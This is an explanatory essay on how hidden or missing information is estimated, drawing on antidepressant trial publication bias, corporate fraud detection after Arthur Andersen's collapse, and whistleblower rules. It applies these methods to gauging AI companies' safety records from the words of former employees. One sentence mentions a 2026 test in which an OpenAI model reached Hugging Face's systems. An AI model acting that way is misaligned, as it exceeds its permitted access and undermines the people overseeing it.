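| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive according to the FDA | 51% | 50% |
| Other trials published openly as not positive | 11% | 47% |
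| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The 2022 paper gives 11% where the original counts give 8% because it classifies the older trials slightly differently. Half of the newer trials succeeded, as before, but journals now openly reported nearly half of the failures. Of the other eight failures, six were never published, and two appeared only in a combined analysis that used a different statistical method and came out positive.

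The newer sample is small, and for the two latest drugs the journals matched the FDA's files. When Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the inflation disappeared. They think new disclosure rules probably helped, though antidepressants had attracted so many lawsuits and so much criticism that the companies might have improved anyway.

### Why a statistical model did worse than the list

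Few fields have a regulator with a complete record of studies, so statisticians have tried to use the published studies alone to estimate what is missing. One method, the selection model, estimates how likely each kind of result is to be published and gives the less likely kinds more weight.

The first step is to estimate the publication rate. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Suppose that 40 published trials fall just inside this threshold and only 10 fall just outside it. There is no reason for nature to produce four times as many results on one side of an arbitrary line as on the other, so the model infers that a trial on the wrong side had a quarter of the normal chance of publication. Then

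estimated number of trials = published trials ÷ publication rate

so each published trial on the wrong side counts as four.

Applying this rate to the antidepressant trials would turn the three openly negative ones into 12. With the 48 apparently positive ones, the model would estimate 60 trials, 80% of them positive. That is closer to the truth than 94%, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate.

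| Assumed publication rate for negative trials | Estimated negative trials | Estimated share positive |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no correction) | 3 | 94% |
| 50% | 6 | 89% |
| 25% | 12 | 80% |
| 12% | 25 | 66% |
| 5% | 60 | 44% |

The true rate was 12%, because journals published three of the 25 trials left after the relabelled ones. A modeller who knew this would still get 66% instead of 51%. The model can restore missing trials, but it treats published results as accurate, and 11 of the 48 trials published as positive weren't positive. Basing the correction on only three trials also adds error from chance. If journals had published two or four of them, the same calculation would have given 74% or 59%.

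Real selection models are more elaborate than this. They fit the publication rate and the spread of true effects together, using every study's result. But they still need enough published failures to estimate the rate, and there are very few when the bias is strong, which is when the models matter most.

Funnel plots, a simpler check, did no better. They show each trial's effect against its size. Small trials' results scatter more widely, so if journals reject the disappointing small ones, one side of the plot looks empty. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* describes these plots for the published trials of 12 antidepressants. None looked lopsided, although the drugs' effects were between 10% and 41% lower in the FDA's files. This is probably because the unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, typically 146 patients compared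 with 153.

The relabelled trials are the hardest to detect. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* combines the 74 older trials with 31 newer ones and concludes that without the FDA's reviews nobody could have known that ten published successes had failed on their original measure. Five more articles reported a negative result but claimed in their summaries that the treatment worked. Former employees of AI companies could likewise leave either a gap in the record or a misleading account. One may say nothing, while another may publish a friendly farewell that mentions good colleagues but omits a rushed test. Correcting only for missing critics would still count the second employee as content.

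The FDA's files also have gaps. They leave out trials run after a drug's approval, and they may leave out drugs that companies abandoned, since companies register the trials they plan to use in an application. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, another analysis of FDA data, reports that the agency's public release lacked key figures for nine trials that had failed to show a benefit. The researchers found the figures for four of those trials on a company's website. Some files were also hard to get. For the eight older drugs, Turner and colleagues relied on paper copies that other researchers had obtained through freedom of information requests. The FDA had held complete evidence on some of these drugs since the 1980s, but doctors couldn't easily use it until somebody compared it with the published journal articles.

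### Trial registration

Medicine's main remedy has been to make researchers list each trial on a public register before they know how it will turn out. Anyone can then notice if the results never appear or, when the entry names the planned outcome, if the researchers report a different one.

The US government opened such a register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would refuse to publish trials that hadn't been registered in advance. Registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required their sponsors to post basic results.

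Compliance has been much weaker than the rules suggest. According to the 2022 paper by Turner and colleagues, the US government had left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected, and many journals that officially required registration still published trials that had registered late or not at all. The Danish study of publication rights started with 1,401 trials that ethics committees had approved in 2012 and early 2013. Its team searched three registers and could not find 794 of the trials. Some of those were probably registered under details that the team couldn't match, because the committees' website gave little information, so 57% overstates the share of trials that went unregistered. Even with the registers, it was hard for an outsider to follow a trial from approval to publication.

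Registration also leaves journals free to reject dull results. Turner and colleagues recommend Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and decides, before anyone has the results, whether to publish the study. More than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, but the leading medical journals had been slow to adopt it.

The FDA's files and the public register differ mostly because of incentives. A company must give the FDA its trial results before it can sell a new drug in the United States, but it has usually faced no penalty for a late or missing entry in the register.

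### What AI has and what it lacks

In both industries the best correction came from records that a court or regulator could demand in full. Wigand's testimony and Dong's article each corrected the record on particular points, and Wigand's testimony also helped draw attention to the tobacco documents, but neither could show how much else was missing. The tobacco archive and the FDA's files let outsiders count what had been kept out of the record, and it was more than most of them had assumed.

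Outsiders can learn about AI companies from some court papers and from people in Wigand's position, some of whom speak despite their contracts. They can also read the companies' own safety reports, but these are much like the journal articles in the antidepressant study. The company chooses which tests to describe and how, so a forecaster can read every report without learning how many tests were run.

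The AI industry has no counterpart to the FDA's list. An AI company doesn't need a regulator's approval to release a model in the United States, so no official holds a complete set of its safety tests with the pass mark for each one fixed in advance. Such a list would expose both distortions that Turner and colleagues found. Suppose a company plans to treat a model as dangerous if it helps beginners complete more than half the steps in making a pathogen, and beginners using the model complete 60%. The company can leave the test out of its report or lead with a different measure on which the model looks safe. If the test were on a list, an outsider would see the planned measure and ask for the result.

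The list would not show how managers reacted to the result. Outsiders would still need an insider to tell them that, as they did with the rewritten minutes at Brown & Williamson.

There has also been no AI litigation on the scale of the tobacco cases. The states could force tobacco companies to open their archives because they had already paid to treat large numbers of sick smokers, but forecasters estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe need companies' documents before there is any damage to sue over.

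## How do researchers estimate financial fraud that nobody reports?

The FDA's files let researchers count the antidepressant trials that journals had missed. Nobody keeps a similar list of frauds, because executives who overstate a company's profits hide it as well as they can. Researchers see only the cases that someone exposes, so

known fraud = actual fraud × chance of detection

Suppose investigators, reporters and employees expose fraud at 3 of every 100 large companies. If they catch half of the companies committing fraud, the true rate is 6 in 100, and if they catch a tenth, it is 30 in 100. The number of known cases is the same either way, so researchers have to estimate the chance of detection from other evidence.

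Researchers could search some companies so thoroughly that no fraud stays hidden, then compare them with companies under ordinary scrutiny. The Enron scandal accidentally created something close to that comparison.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the five big accounting firms that audited, or checked, the published accounts of large US companies. In late 2001 its client Enron, an energy company, fell apart in an accounting scandal. Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice, and the firm's audit business collapsed. Its other clients, about a fifth of large listed companies in the United States, needed new auditors.

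Those auditors had strong reasons to search the books they inherited, because none of them wanted to approve the accounts of another Enron. Reporters, short-sellers and the companies' own directors were suspicious too. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used this extra scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally goes undetected.

They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only misconduct that had begun before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody committing fraud before that date could have known that scrutiny was about to rise, so the collapse could not have deterred them.

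The estimate rests on two assumptions. One is that Andersen's clients had committed as much fraud as other companies. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it. If a share *F* of companies in both groups had committed fraud, and ordinary scrutiny catches a share *d* of it, then the discovery rate is *F* × *d* at the other companies and *F* at the former Andersen clients. Dividing the first by the second leaves *d*:

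chance of detection = discovery rate at other companies ÷ discovery rate at former Andersen clients

Dyck and colleagues did this for four kinds of misconduct. The totals and ratios they report imply the following counts.

| Kind of misconduct | Former Andersen clients (353) | Other companies (2,404) | Share normally detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed through an auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
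| Corrected accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Enforcement releases by the SEC | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |
| Shareholder lawsuits alleging fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |

The researchers trust the first two rows most, because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but would probably miss something like a price-fixing deal. Combining those two rows gives a detection rate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. In an average year from 1998 to 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing an alleged fraud that later led to a shareholder lawsuit. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives an estimate that about 10% of large companies were committing securities fraud in an average year.

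That last step applies a detection rate measured on accounting problems to a broader class of fraud. Using the lawsuits' detection rate of 47% instead would give an estimate of about 7%. The companies settled these cases without a verdict, so the study measures only alleged fraud.

### Objections to the estimate

Either assumption could be wrong, and the two errors push in opposite directions. The full relationship is

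chance of detection = measured ratio × share of Andersen clients' fraud that came out × (fraud rate at Andersen clients ÷ fraud rate elsewhere)

If the extra scrutiny exposed only 70% of the fraud at former Andersen clients, the true detection rate would be 0.33 × 0.7, or 23%. This is why Dyck and colleagues describe their figure as an upper limit on detection. Some of the scrutiny was probably not thorough, because about a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to a new firm. A general rise in vigilance after Enron would also make the estimate too high, because it would have exposed more fraud than usual at the other companies.

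But if Andersen's clients had committed 1.5 times as much fraud as other companies, the detection rate would be 0.33 × 1.5, or 50%. There is some reason to suspect they did. An earlier paper, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), cited research showing that Andersen's auditing was known to have deteriorated before Enron. A lax auditor might attract dishonest clients. Even if it didn't, it would miss more of its clients' frauds, leaving a backlog for the next auditor to find.

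To check whether Andersen's clients were more prone to misconduct, the later study compares them with other companies on eight measures for 1998 to 2000, including two scores that accounting researchers use to predict manipulation. Andersen's clients do not look significantly worse on any of them. Somewhat more of them had corrected accounts (16.4% of companies against 13.7%), but the gap could be due to chance. If it is real, the detection rate for corrected accounts would rise from 34% to about 40%. Dyck and colleagues also repeated the comparison for discoveries made in 2004 to 2006, after the panic had faded, and found similar rates in the two groups. This suggests that Andersen's clients were not unusually prone to misconduct.

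Frightened auditors may also have objected to accounts that were merely debatable. If 10 of the 51 corrections at former Andersen clients came from excessive caution, the detection rate for that row would be about 42%.

The estimate for fraud exposed through auditors is fragile because it depends on seven companies. When Dyck and colleagues left out communications and transport companies, it doubled from 29% to 59% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from full detection. The estimate for corrected accounts barely changed, whichever industry or region they left out.

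The estimate has also changed. In a 2014 draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, the same researchers estimated that a quarter of frauds were detected and that one in seven large companies were committing fraud.

Other methods give very different answers, mostly because they count different things. Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues (2023), in *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation*, trained statistical models on cases that regulators had punished, then used them to estimate how many companies behaved similarly. By their estimate, 22.3% of listed companies misreport in an average year, and regulators eventually punish only 3.5% of those that start. The 3.5% covers only punishment by regulators, which is a much higher bar than exposure by anyone. Forbes (2020) described a study of accounting errors that companies later corrected, in which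 the SEC had already asked about 34% of the errors. The similarity to the Andersen figure is a coincidence, because the study left out errors that nobody ever corrected.

A forecaster therefore can't use one third as the general rate at which companies' secrets come out. Even among US listed companies, the rate ranges from a few per cent to about half, depending on how misconduct and detection are defined.

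### Who exposes fraud

In the earlier paper, Dyck and colleagues investigated who had first brought each known fraud to light. They studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004, reading about 800 news articles per case. They often disagreed with the popular account. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called the whistleblower.

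In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's management or board exposed the fraud. Employees exposed the most of these (17%), followed by short-sellers (14.5%), industry regulators and the media (13% each) and auditors (10.5%). The SEC exposed about 7%.

Combining the two papers gives a rough estimate of how rarely employees are the first to expose fraud. The researchers found 27 employee whistleblowers among the 216 known frauds, or 12.5%. If only a third of frauds come to light, employees were the first to expose about 4% of all frauds. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because an employee may have secretly tipped off the reporter who got the credit. Still, Dyck and colleagues think that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing, so in most cases everyone who knew kept quiet.

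In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower was fired, quit under pressure or lost much of their former role after speaking up. More than a third of employee whistleblowers hid their identity. Whistleblowers chose to speak, so they probably expected less retaliation than the colleagues who stayed silent.

Employees exposed a larger share of frauds where they could collect a reward. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reveals fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of what it recovers. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so this reward is often available to healthcare employees, and employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained after controlling for two other ways healthcare companies might differ, regulation and the number of layers of management. The prospect of a reward did not produce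 more frivolous lawsuits. By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron, had any effect, though they had only about two years of data from after the law passed.

Baker (2026), a researcher at RAND, reached a similar view about AI after studying 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries. He recommends that a whistleblower programme for AI should pay people who report violations, protect them and let them report anonymously.

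### Stock options for ordinary staff

If rewards encourage employees to speak, companies can also reward them for staying quiet. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, looked for evidence that companies do this by granting stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price.

Suppose an employee holds options to buy 10,000 shares at $40 each, and the shares trade at $50. She would gain $100,000 if she exercised the options today. In the earlier paper by Dyck and colleagues, share prices fell by about 20% on average around the day a fraud came to light. A fall of that size would take the price to $40, so reporting a fraud would cost her the $100,000 even though no contract forbids it.

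Call and colleagues studied 784 shareholder lawsuits over financial misreporting, brought against 663 companies from 1996 to 2011. They compared these companies with others that faced no such allegation, and with the same companies in other years. The figures come from a summary of the results by Posner (2016), a lawyer.

| Options granted to ordinary staff | Share of the company's stock |
|---|---|
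| Misreporting companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Misreporting companies, during it | 2.49% |
| Misreporting companies, after discovery | 1.67% |
| Comparison companies | 1.62% |
| During misreporting, where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| During misreporting, where no employee did | 2.44% |

The last two rows matter most here. Among companies that were misreporting, those whose employees did not blow the whistle had granted 78% more stock options than those whose employees did. Their staff also held options on a larger share of the company's stock, 6.14% compared with 3.47%.

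Columbia Business School (2016), where Rajgopal teaches, quoted him as saying that even a small increase in stock-based incentives can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing. This claim is slightly too strong for the evidence, which Call and colleagues call circumstantial because they could not observe why any employee spoke or stayed silent.

Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, agreed that the evidence was circumstantial and found parts of it puzzling. For example, a company that is short of cash may pay its staff in options and also be tempted to inflate its profits, without intending the options to keep them quiet. Company size could also account for part of the raw gap, because a large company usually hands out a smaller percentage of its stock and has more people who might talk.

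Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, tested two of the alternative explanations, shortage of cash and overvalued shares, and found that neither explained their results. But they were studying whether options are associated with earnings manipulation, so their test is weaker evidence on whether options keep witnesses quiet.

This is the closest parallel in finance to OpenAI's old equity threat. One difference is that everyone who holds options loses money when bad news lowers the share price, even if the source stays anonymous. An equity threat affects only the person who speaks, and only if the company can identify them, but it applies even to criticism that leaves the price unchanged. In the earlier example of a leaver with $2 million in units, criticism that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost the leaver $20,000,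 a tenth of the expected cost of the threat.

So the threat was probably the stronger deterrent, but the options study suggests that some of the pressure to stay quiet would remain without it. AI companies pay much of their staff in equity and can keep doing so after deleting every gag clause. The study can't show how much equity lowers the share of insiders who speak up, because it doesn't count the people who knew. It only compares companies where someone spoke with companies where nobody did.

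### Forecasts from analysts who stay

Stock analysts also leave gaps in the record. A study by McNichols and O'Brien found that they tend to stop covering companies they dislike. Suppose five analysts expect a company to earn $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5 a share, an average of $3. If the two most pessimistic analysts stop covering the company, the average published forecast rises to $4, although nobody has changed their mind or written anything false.

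Investors can at least see when the number of analysts covering a company falls from five to three in a year. Outsiders can see just as easily when two safety researchers leave an AI company, but people leave jobs for many more reasons than analysts drop stocks.

Analysts who expose fraud tend to have secure careers. In the earlier paper by Dyck and colleagues, half of them were on a magazine's list of star analysts, compared with about 10% of the other analysts covering the same companies. Senior people are also prominent among the AI company employees who criticise their industry while keeping their jobs.

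### A rule that protects reports to the regulator

Since August 2011, the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their tips lead to large penalties. By October 2016 it had paid out more than $100 million, according to Posner. The programme's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding contact with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

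The SEC first used the rule against gag clauses in April 2015. KBR, an engineering and construction company, had made witnesses in its internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' permission. The SEC knew of nobody the statement had stopped from speaking, and acted on the wording alone. KBR paid $130,000 and changed the statement.

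Penalties later grew. In September 2023 the hedge fund manager D. E. Shaw agreed to pay $10 million. It had required about 400 departing employees to declare, before receiving deferred pay and other benefits, that they had filed no complaints with any government agency. OpenAI's exit agreement similarly required departing employees to sign to get money they had probably been counting on. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan's brokerage arm paid $18 million, then a record for a case about this rule alone, over agreements that barred customers from contacting the SEC on their own initiative.

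In September 2024 the SEC fined seven companies a total of more than $3 million for making employees give up their right to whistleblower rewards, a term also alleged in the complaint about OpenAI. In January 2025 it found that Two Sigma, another hedge fund manager, had made departing employees declare that they had filed no complaints, though the case was mostly about weaknesses in the firm's trading models.

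The rule covers private companies, so it can apply to AI companies that have never sold shares to the public. In 2023 the SEC used it to penalise Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company. But a report has to concern a possible securities violation. A researcher could report that her company had told investors a model passed a test it had failed. If the company had released the model legally and told investors the truth, she would have little to report, however worried she was.

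Rule 21F-17 also does little for the public record. The SEC keeps tips confidential and usually publishes something only if it brings a case, which can take years. A non-disparagement clause that exempts reports to regulators can satisfy the rule and still forbid employees to tell a reporter the same things. An outsider might then see no testimony about a company whose staff had sent the SEC a dozen tips.

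### What would an Andersen event look like in AI?

To copy the Andersen study, forecasters would need an event that suddenly raised scrutiny of some AI companies for reasons unrelated to how those companies behave. Enron's collapse did this by throwing suspicion on hundreds of companies that merely shared its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

The extra scrutiny would also have to reach inside the companies. The auditors who replaced Andersen could read their new clients' books, whatever the staff had signed. If an event only brought more reporters to an AI company, they would face the same NDAs. Researchers would need something more definite to count than "poor safety culture," such as tests that a company's published framework required but nobody ran.

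Scandals at the AI companies fail the first condition. Piper's 2024 reports drew attention to OpenAI because of its own exit agreement. If reporters then found more problems there than at its rivals, that could be because OpenAI had more problems or because more reporters were looking. The same uncertainty applies to the 2026 test in which an OpenAI model reached Hugging Face's systems.

States passed the laws that loosened gag clauses for reasons unrelated to any AI company's conduct. But California's laws covered both OpenAI and Anthropic, so researchers cannot use one company as a comparison for the other, and the laws protected only speech about unlawful acts.

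A stock market listing would force a company to describe its risks to investors and expose it to lawsuits if it misled them. But companies choose when to list, and one with something to hide can wait. Copyright lawsuits are more promising, because authors sue over training data regardless of the company's safety record, and the court can order the company to hand over internal documents. However, the lawyers will mostly ask about training data, and judges often keep such documents sealed.

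The nearest match would be a scandal at an outside organisation that tests models for several AI companies. If it had approved one client's dangerous model, its other clients would need a new tester to repeat their tests. Researchers could then compare those clients with companies that had used other testers. The objection about lax auditors would apply here too, since some companies might have picked that tester because it was lenient.

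A regulator could avoid the problem by choosing which companies to inspect by lottery, because extra scrutiny would then depend only on chance. The regulator would need the power to read internal files and interview staff regardless of their contracts.

Even then, the AI industry has too few companies to produce a precise estimate quickly. Suppose a regulator inspects three of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, each of the nine has broken two safety commitments, and ordinary scrutiny catches a third of such breaches. The inspectors would find all six breaches at their three companies, and outsiders would find four of the twelve at the other six. Dividing the outsiders' finds per company by the inspectors' finds per company gives the right detection rate, (4 ÷ 6) ÷ (6 ÷ 3), or 33%. But with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to more than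 100%. After ten yearly lotteries with similar results, it would narrow to roughly 22% to 50%, about as precise as the Andersen estimate, but too late for a forecast about the next few years.

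## Can statistical methods correct an estimate of a company's safety culture?

The researchers who studied drug trials and accounting fraud corrected the record using outside sources, such as a regulator's files or a new auditor. Forecasters judging an AI company usually have only some former employees' public statements and a rough count of departures. Statisticians have several methods for estimating what silent people think from data like these.

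In a hypothetical example, 400 people have left a company. Forty of them have spoken publicly about its safety culture, 24 critically and 16 favourably, and the other 360 have said nothing. A forecaster wants to know how many of the 400 think the company handles safety badly, whether or not they say so. Among the 40 who spoke, 60% were critical.

### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious approach is to assume nothing about the silent leavers. If all 360 are content, 24 of the 400 are critical, or 6%. If all 360 are critics, the total is 384, or 96%. In general:

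lowest possible share = share critical among speakers × share who spoke

highest possible share = lowest possible share + share who stayed silent

The gap between the two always equals the share of former employees who stayed silent, which is 90 percentage points here. Hearing from more of them narrows the gap only if a larger proportion speak.

The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of such bounds in 1989. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) restates his "law of decreasing credibility", that the stronger the assumptions behind a conclusion, the less believable it is. Worst-case bounds need only very weak assumptions, but AI data may not meet even those. Companies don't publish how many employees leave, so outsiders have to count names, as the LessWrong users did for OpenAI. The bounds also assume that speakers are sincere. If some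 of the 16 admirers praised the company only to keep its goodwill, even the upper bound of 96% is too low.

Pollsters have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) examined a New York Times poll from the summer of 2024. Callers tried more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 responded. Among those who chose between the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. That margin assumes that people who didn't respond think like those who did. Without that assumption, the estimate is 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. The same calculation for the invented company gives 51%, plus or minus 45 points.

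A forecaster can narrow the bounds by making a weak assumption about the people who stayed silent. When Dominitz and Manski assumed that between 30% and 70% of the silent voters backed Trump, the margin fell to 19.7 points. If between 10% and 50% of the 360 silent leavers are critical, then between 15% and 51% of all 400 leavers are. Tudball, Hughes and colleagues (2019) developed interval estimates that researchers can narrow in a similar way, using facts about the whole population.

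Knowing only the direction of the bias still narrows the estimate. If critics are more willing to speak than contented leavers, critics must be less common among those who stay silent, and the true share of critics lies between 6% and the uncorrected figure of 60%. If a gag clause has made critics less willing to speak than contented leavers, the share lies between 60% and 96%.

### Reweighting by speaking rates

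To get a single number, the forecaster can run the odds rule from the restaurant example backwards:

true odds of critical to content = observed odds ÷ (critics' speaking rate ÷ contented leavers' speaking rate)

The observed odds are 24 to 16, or 1.5. If critics are four times as likely to speak, the true odds are 1.5 ÷ 4, or 0.375, so 27% of leavers are critical. The table gives the result for other ratios and the speaking rates each one implies.

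| Critics' speaking rate ÷ contented leavers' rate | Share of all leavers who are critical | Critics who spoke | Contented leavers who spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.5 | 6% | 100% | 4% |
| 10 | 13% | 46% | 5% |
| 4 | 27% | 22% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 43% | 14% | 7% |
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 75% | 8% | 16% |
| 1/16 | 96% | 6% | 100% |

The top and bottom rows are the worst-case bounds again. Every row produces 24 critics and 16 admirers, so we can't use the public record to choose between them. The corrected estimate depends on a ratio that nobody outside the company can observe.

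Some rows imply speaking rates that are hard to believe. At a ratio of 10, almost half of all critics would have gone public, which is unlikely at a company with a harsh clause. At a ratio of one half, contented leavers would be twice as likely to speak as critics, but contented people seldom bother to speak. Most forecasters would choose a ratio between 4 and 1, which still allows the share of critics to be anywhere from 27% to 60%.

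Knowing a company's contract terms helps place it in that range. Suppose critics without a gag clause would be four times as likely to speak as contented leavers, though this ratio is a guess. A plain non-disparagement clause that cut critics' rate of speaking by a third, as the Glassdoor evidence suggests, would lower the ratio to 2.7 and raise the estimate from 27% to 36%. A clause that cut it by three-quarters, the rough guess for OpenAI's old agreement, would lower the ratio to 1 and raise the estimate to 60%.

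Pollsters often weight answers by age, sex or education instead. A forecaster could do this by team. Suppose 100 of the 400 leavers came from safety teams. Of the 40 who spoke, 20 came from safety teams, and 16 of those were critical, as were 8 of the other 20. Weighting each group by its share of all leavers gives 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40%, or 50% critical. As with the restaurant's lunch and dinner diners, this works only if the silent members of each group think like the ones who spoke. Dominitz and Manski conclude that if nothing is known about the people who don't respond, such weighting can't reduce the bias.

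Statisticians can sometimes estimate the missing ratio if they have a non-response instrument, which *Estimation with missing not at random binary outcomes via exponential tilts* (2025) describes as a characteristic that affects people's answers but not whether they respond. A leaver's old team probably wouldn't qualify. Safety researchers probably worry more than salespeople, but they are also more likely to know a reporter, which could affect whether they speak publicly. The paper offers a method for yes-or-no answers that needs no instrument, but it assumes a particular mathematical form for the relationship between answers and silence, and a forecaster couldn't check that assumption for AI leavers.

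### Learning from people who speak late

Some surveys record how many attempts it took to reach each person, and people who respond only on a later call may resemble those who never respond. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) uses these records to correct survey estimates of voter turnout. Its method could also apply to former employees if some speak within, say, a year of leaving and others speak later.

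Two waves of speaking out divide former employees into six groups, because each person is critical or content and spoke early, late or never. The record shows the size of the four groups that spoke and the total number who stayed silent, but not how many of the silent were critical. The method estimates that number by assuming that the link between people's views and their readiness to speak is the same in both waves. If critics are much readier to speak, more of them go public early, so fewer are left for the second wave and their share of the speakers falls. A steeper fall therefore means that a larger proportion of all critics spoke.

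If each wave at the invented company had 12 critics and 8 admirers, the estimate would be 60%. If one critic had spoken earlier, so that the first wave had 13 critics and the second had 11, the estimate would fall to 19%. If one had waited, so that the first wave had 11 and the second had 13, it would rise to 87%. The method works for surveys with thousands of respondents, but not for 40 leavers.

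The method's assumption also fails when a company drops a gag clause between the two waves, which is when forecasters most need it to hold. Critics become readier to speak, so more of them appear in the second wave, and the method would then overestimate how many are still silent.

### Heckman's selection model

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman devised a way to correct for missing wage data. Researchers see wages only for people who have jobs, and people who could earn little may be less likely to take one. When his method is applied to former employees, with the concern of each one who speaks out scored from 0 to 10, it has two steps.

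The first step uses data on all 400 leavers, such as their team and years of service, to estimate each one's probability of speaking. From that probability the forecaster calculates a quantity called the inverse Mills ratio, which is larger for people who were unlikely to speak. It is about 0.8 for someone with a 50% chance of speaking and about 1.75 for someone with a 10% chance. The second step fits an equation to the speakers alone:

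concern = *a* + *b* × characteristics + *c* × inverse Mills ratio

If *c* is negative, the speakers are less worried than similar people who stayed silent. Leaving out the last term then gives an estimate of the average concern among everyone, including those who did not speak.

Selection models need an exclusion restriction, a variable that affects who speaks but not what they think. In a health survey, for example, a persuasive interviewer may get more people to take an HIV test but can't change who is infected. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates*, which covers surveys in seven African countries, recommends these models when many people refuse testing, refusal probably depends on HIV status, and a plausible exclusion restriction is available.

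Many researchers have used Heckman's method without an exclusion restriction. Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007), in *Is the Magic Still There?*, reviewed 25 articles in a leading criminology journal that used some form of it and found a potentially valid restriction in only four. Wolfolds and Siegel (2019), in *Misaccounting for endogeneity*, found that 54 of 165 papers on business strategy claimed to have one. In their simulations, Heckman's method without an exclusion restriction was often less reliable than no correction.

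*Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) disputes the need for an excluded variable and proposes a model that works without one if at least one characteristic varies continuously, as age does. The model might help with large datasets, but its results would be hard to trust with 40 speakers.

A change in contract terms looks like a natural exclusion restriction, because deleting a clause doesn't change what departing employees saw at work. Suppose 200 of the 400 left under a non-disparagement clause, and 16 of them spoke, 8 critically. The company then dropped the clause, and 24 of the next 200 leavers spoke, 16 critically. Suppose also that both groups held the same mix of views.

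The recorded view is yes or no, so the forecaster needs a version of Heckman's model built for such outcomes. Bushway and colleagues list applying the standard version to them as a common error. Fitted to these figures, the yes-or-no version estimates that 96% of leavers are critical. It treats the clause as an obstacle that everyone faces. Removing the clause produced eight extra speakers, all of them critics, so the model implies that the people who are still silent are critics too.

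But a non-disparagement clause never stopped contented leavers from speaking, so removing it could make only critics more likely to speak. The figures would be the same if 20% of each group were critical, critics' speaking rate rose from 20% to 40%, and 5% of contented leavers spoke in both groups. Without the model's assumption about who faces the obstacle, the data show only that the critical share is between 8% and 96%.

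Real contract changes also came when views were changing. People who left OpenAI after May 2024 had seen it dissolve its main safety team, so they may have been more critical than earlier leavers whatever their contracts said. The people OpenAI released from gag clauses after they had left are a better test, because their experience of the company was over. But they learned of their release just as the press was exposing OpenAI's threats to leavers' equity, which could have turned some contented leavers into critics. At Google DeepMind, new contracts omit the lifetime clause, but few people who signed them will have left yet.

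### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by netting some, marking them, releasing them and netting again. If a quarter of the second catch carries a mark, the first net probably caught about a quarter of the lake's fish. Epidemiologists apply the same reasoning to people who appear on more than one list, such as drug users known to both clinics and the police. With two lists, the formula is

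total = people on list A × people on list B ÷ people on both

Suppose that 16 of the company's 24 public critics signed an open letter, 12 gave interviews and 4 did both. The estimated total is 16 × 12 ÷ 4, or 48 critics, half of whom have never spoken publicly. Those 48 would be 12% of all leavers.

The formula works only if being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other (*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, 2024). Reporters break this condition whenever they look for interviewees among the people who signed a letter. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) studies a similar problem, in which services refer people to one another, and shows that counting these "precaptured" people as true recaptures can seriously bias the result. If reporters had found two of the four people on both lists through the letter, only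 ten interviews would be independent of it, and two of those would be with signers. The estimate would then be 16 × 10 ÷ 2, or 80 critics instead of 48.

French health records have a comparable flaw. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the hospital doctors who record a diagnosis are often the people who notify the other registers. This kind of link makes the estimated total too low. The estimate is too high when people on one list are less likely to appear on another, which probably also happens with some AI testimony. A person who leaks documents, for example, has good reason not to sign a letter, because signing would make them an obvious suspect.

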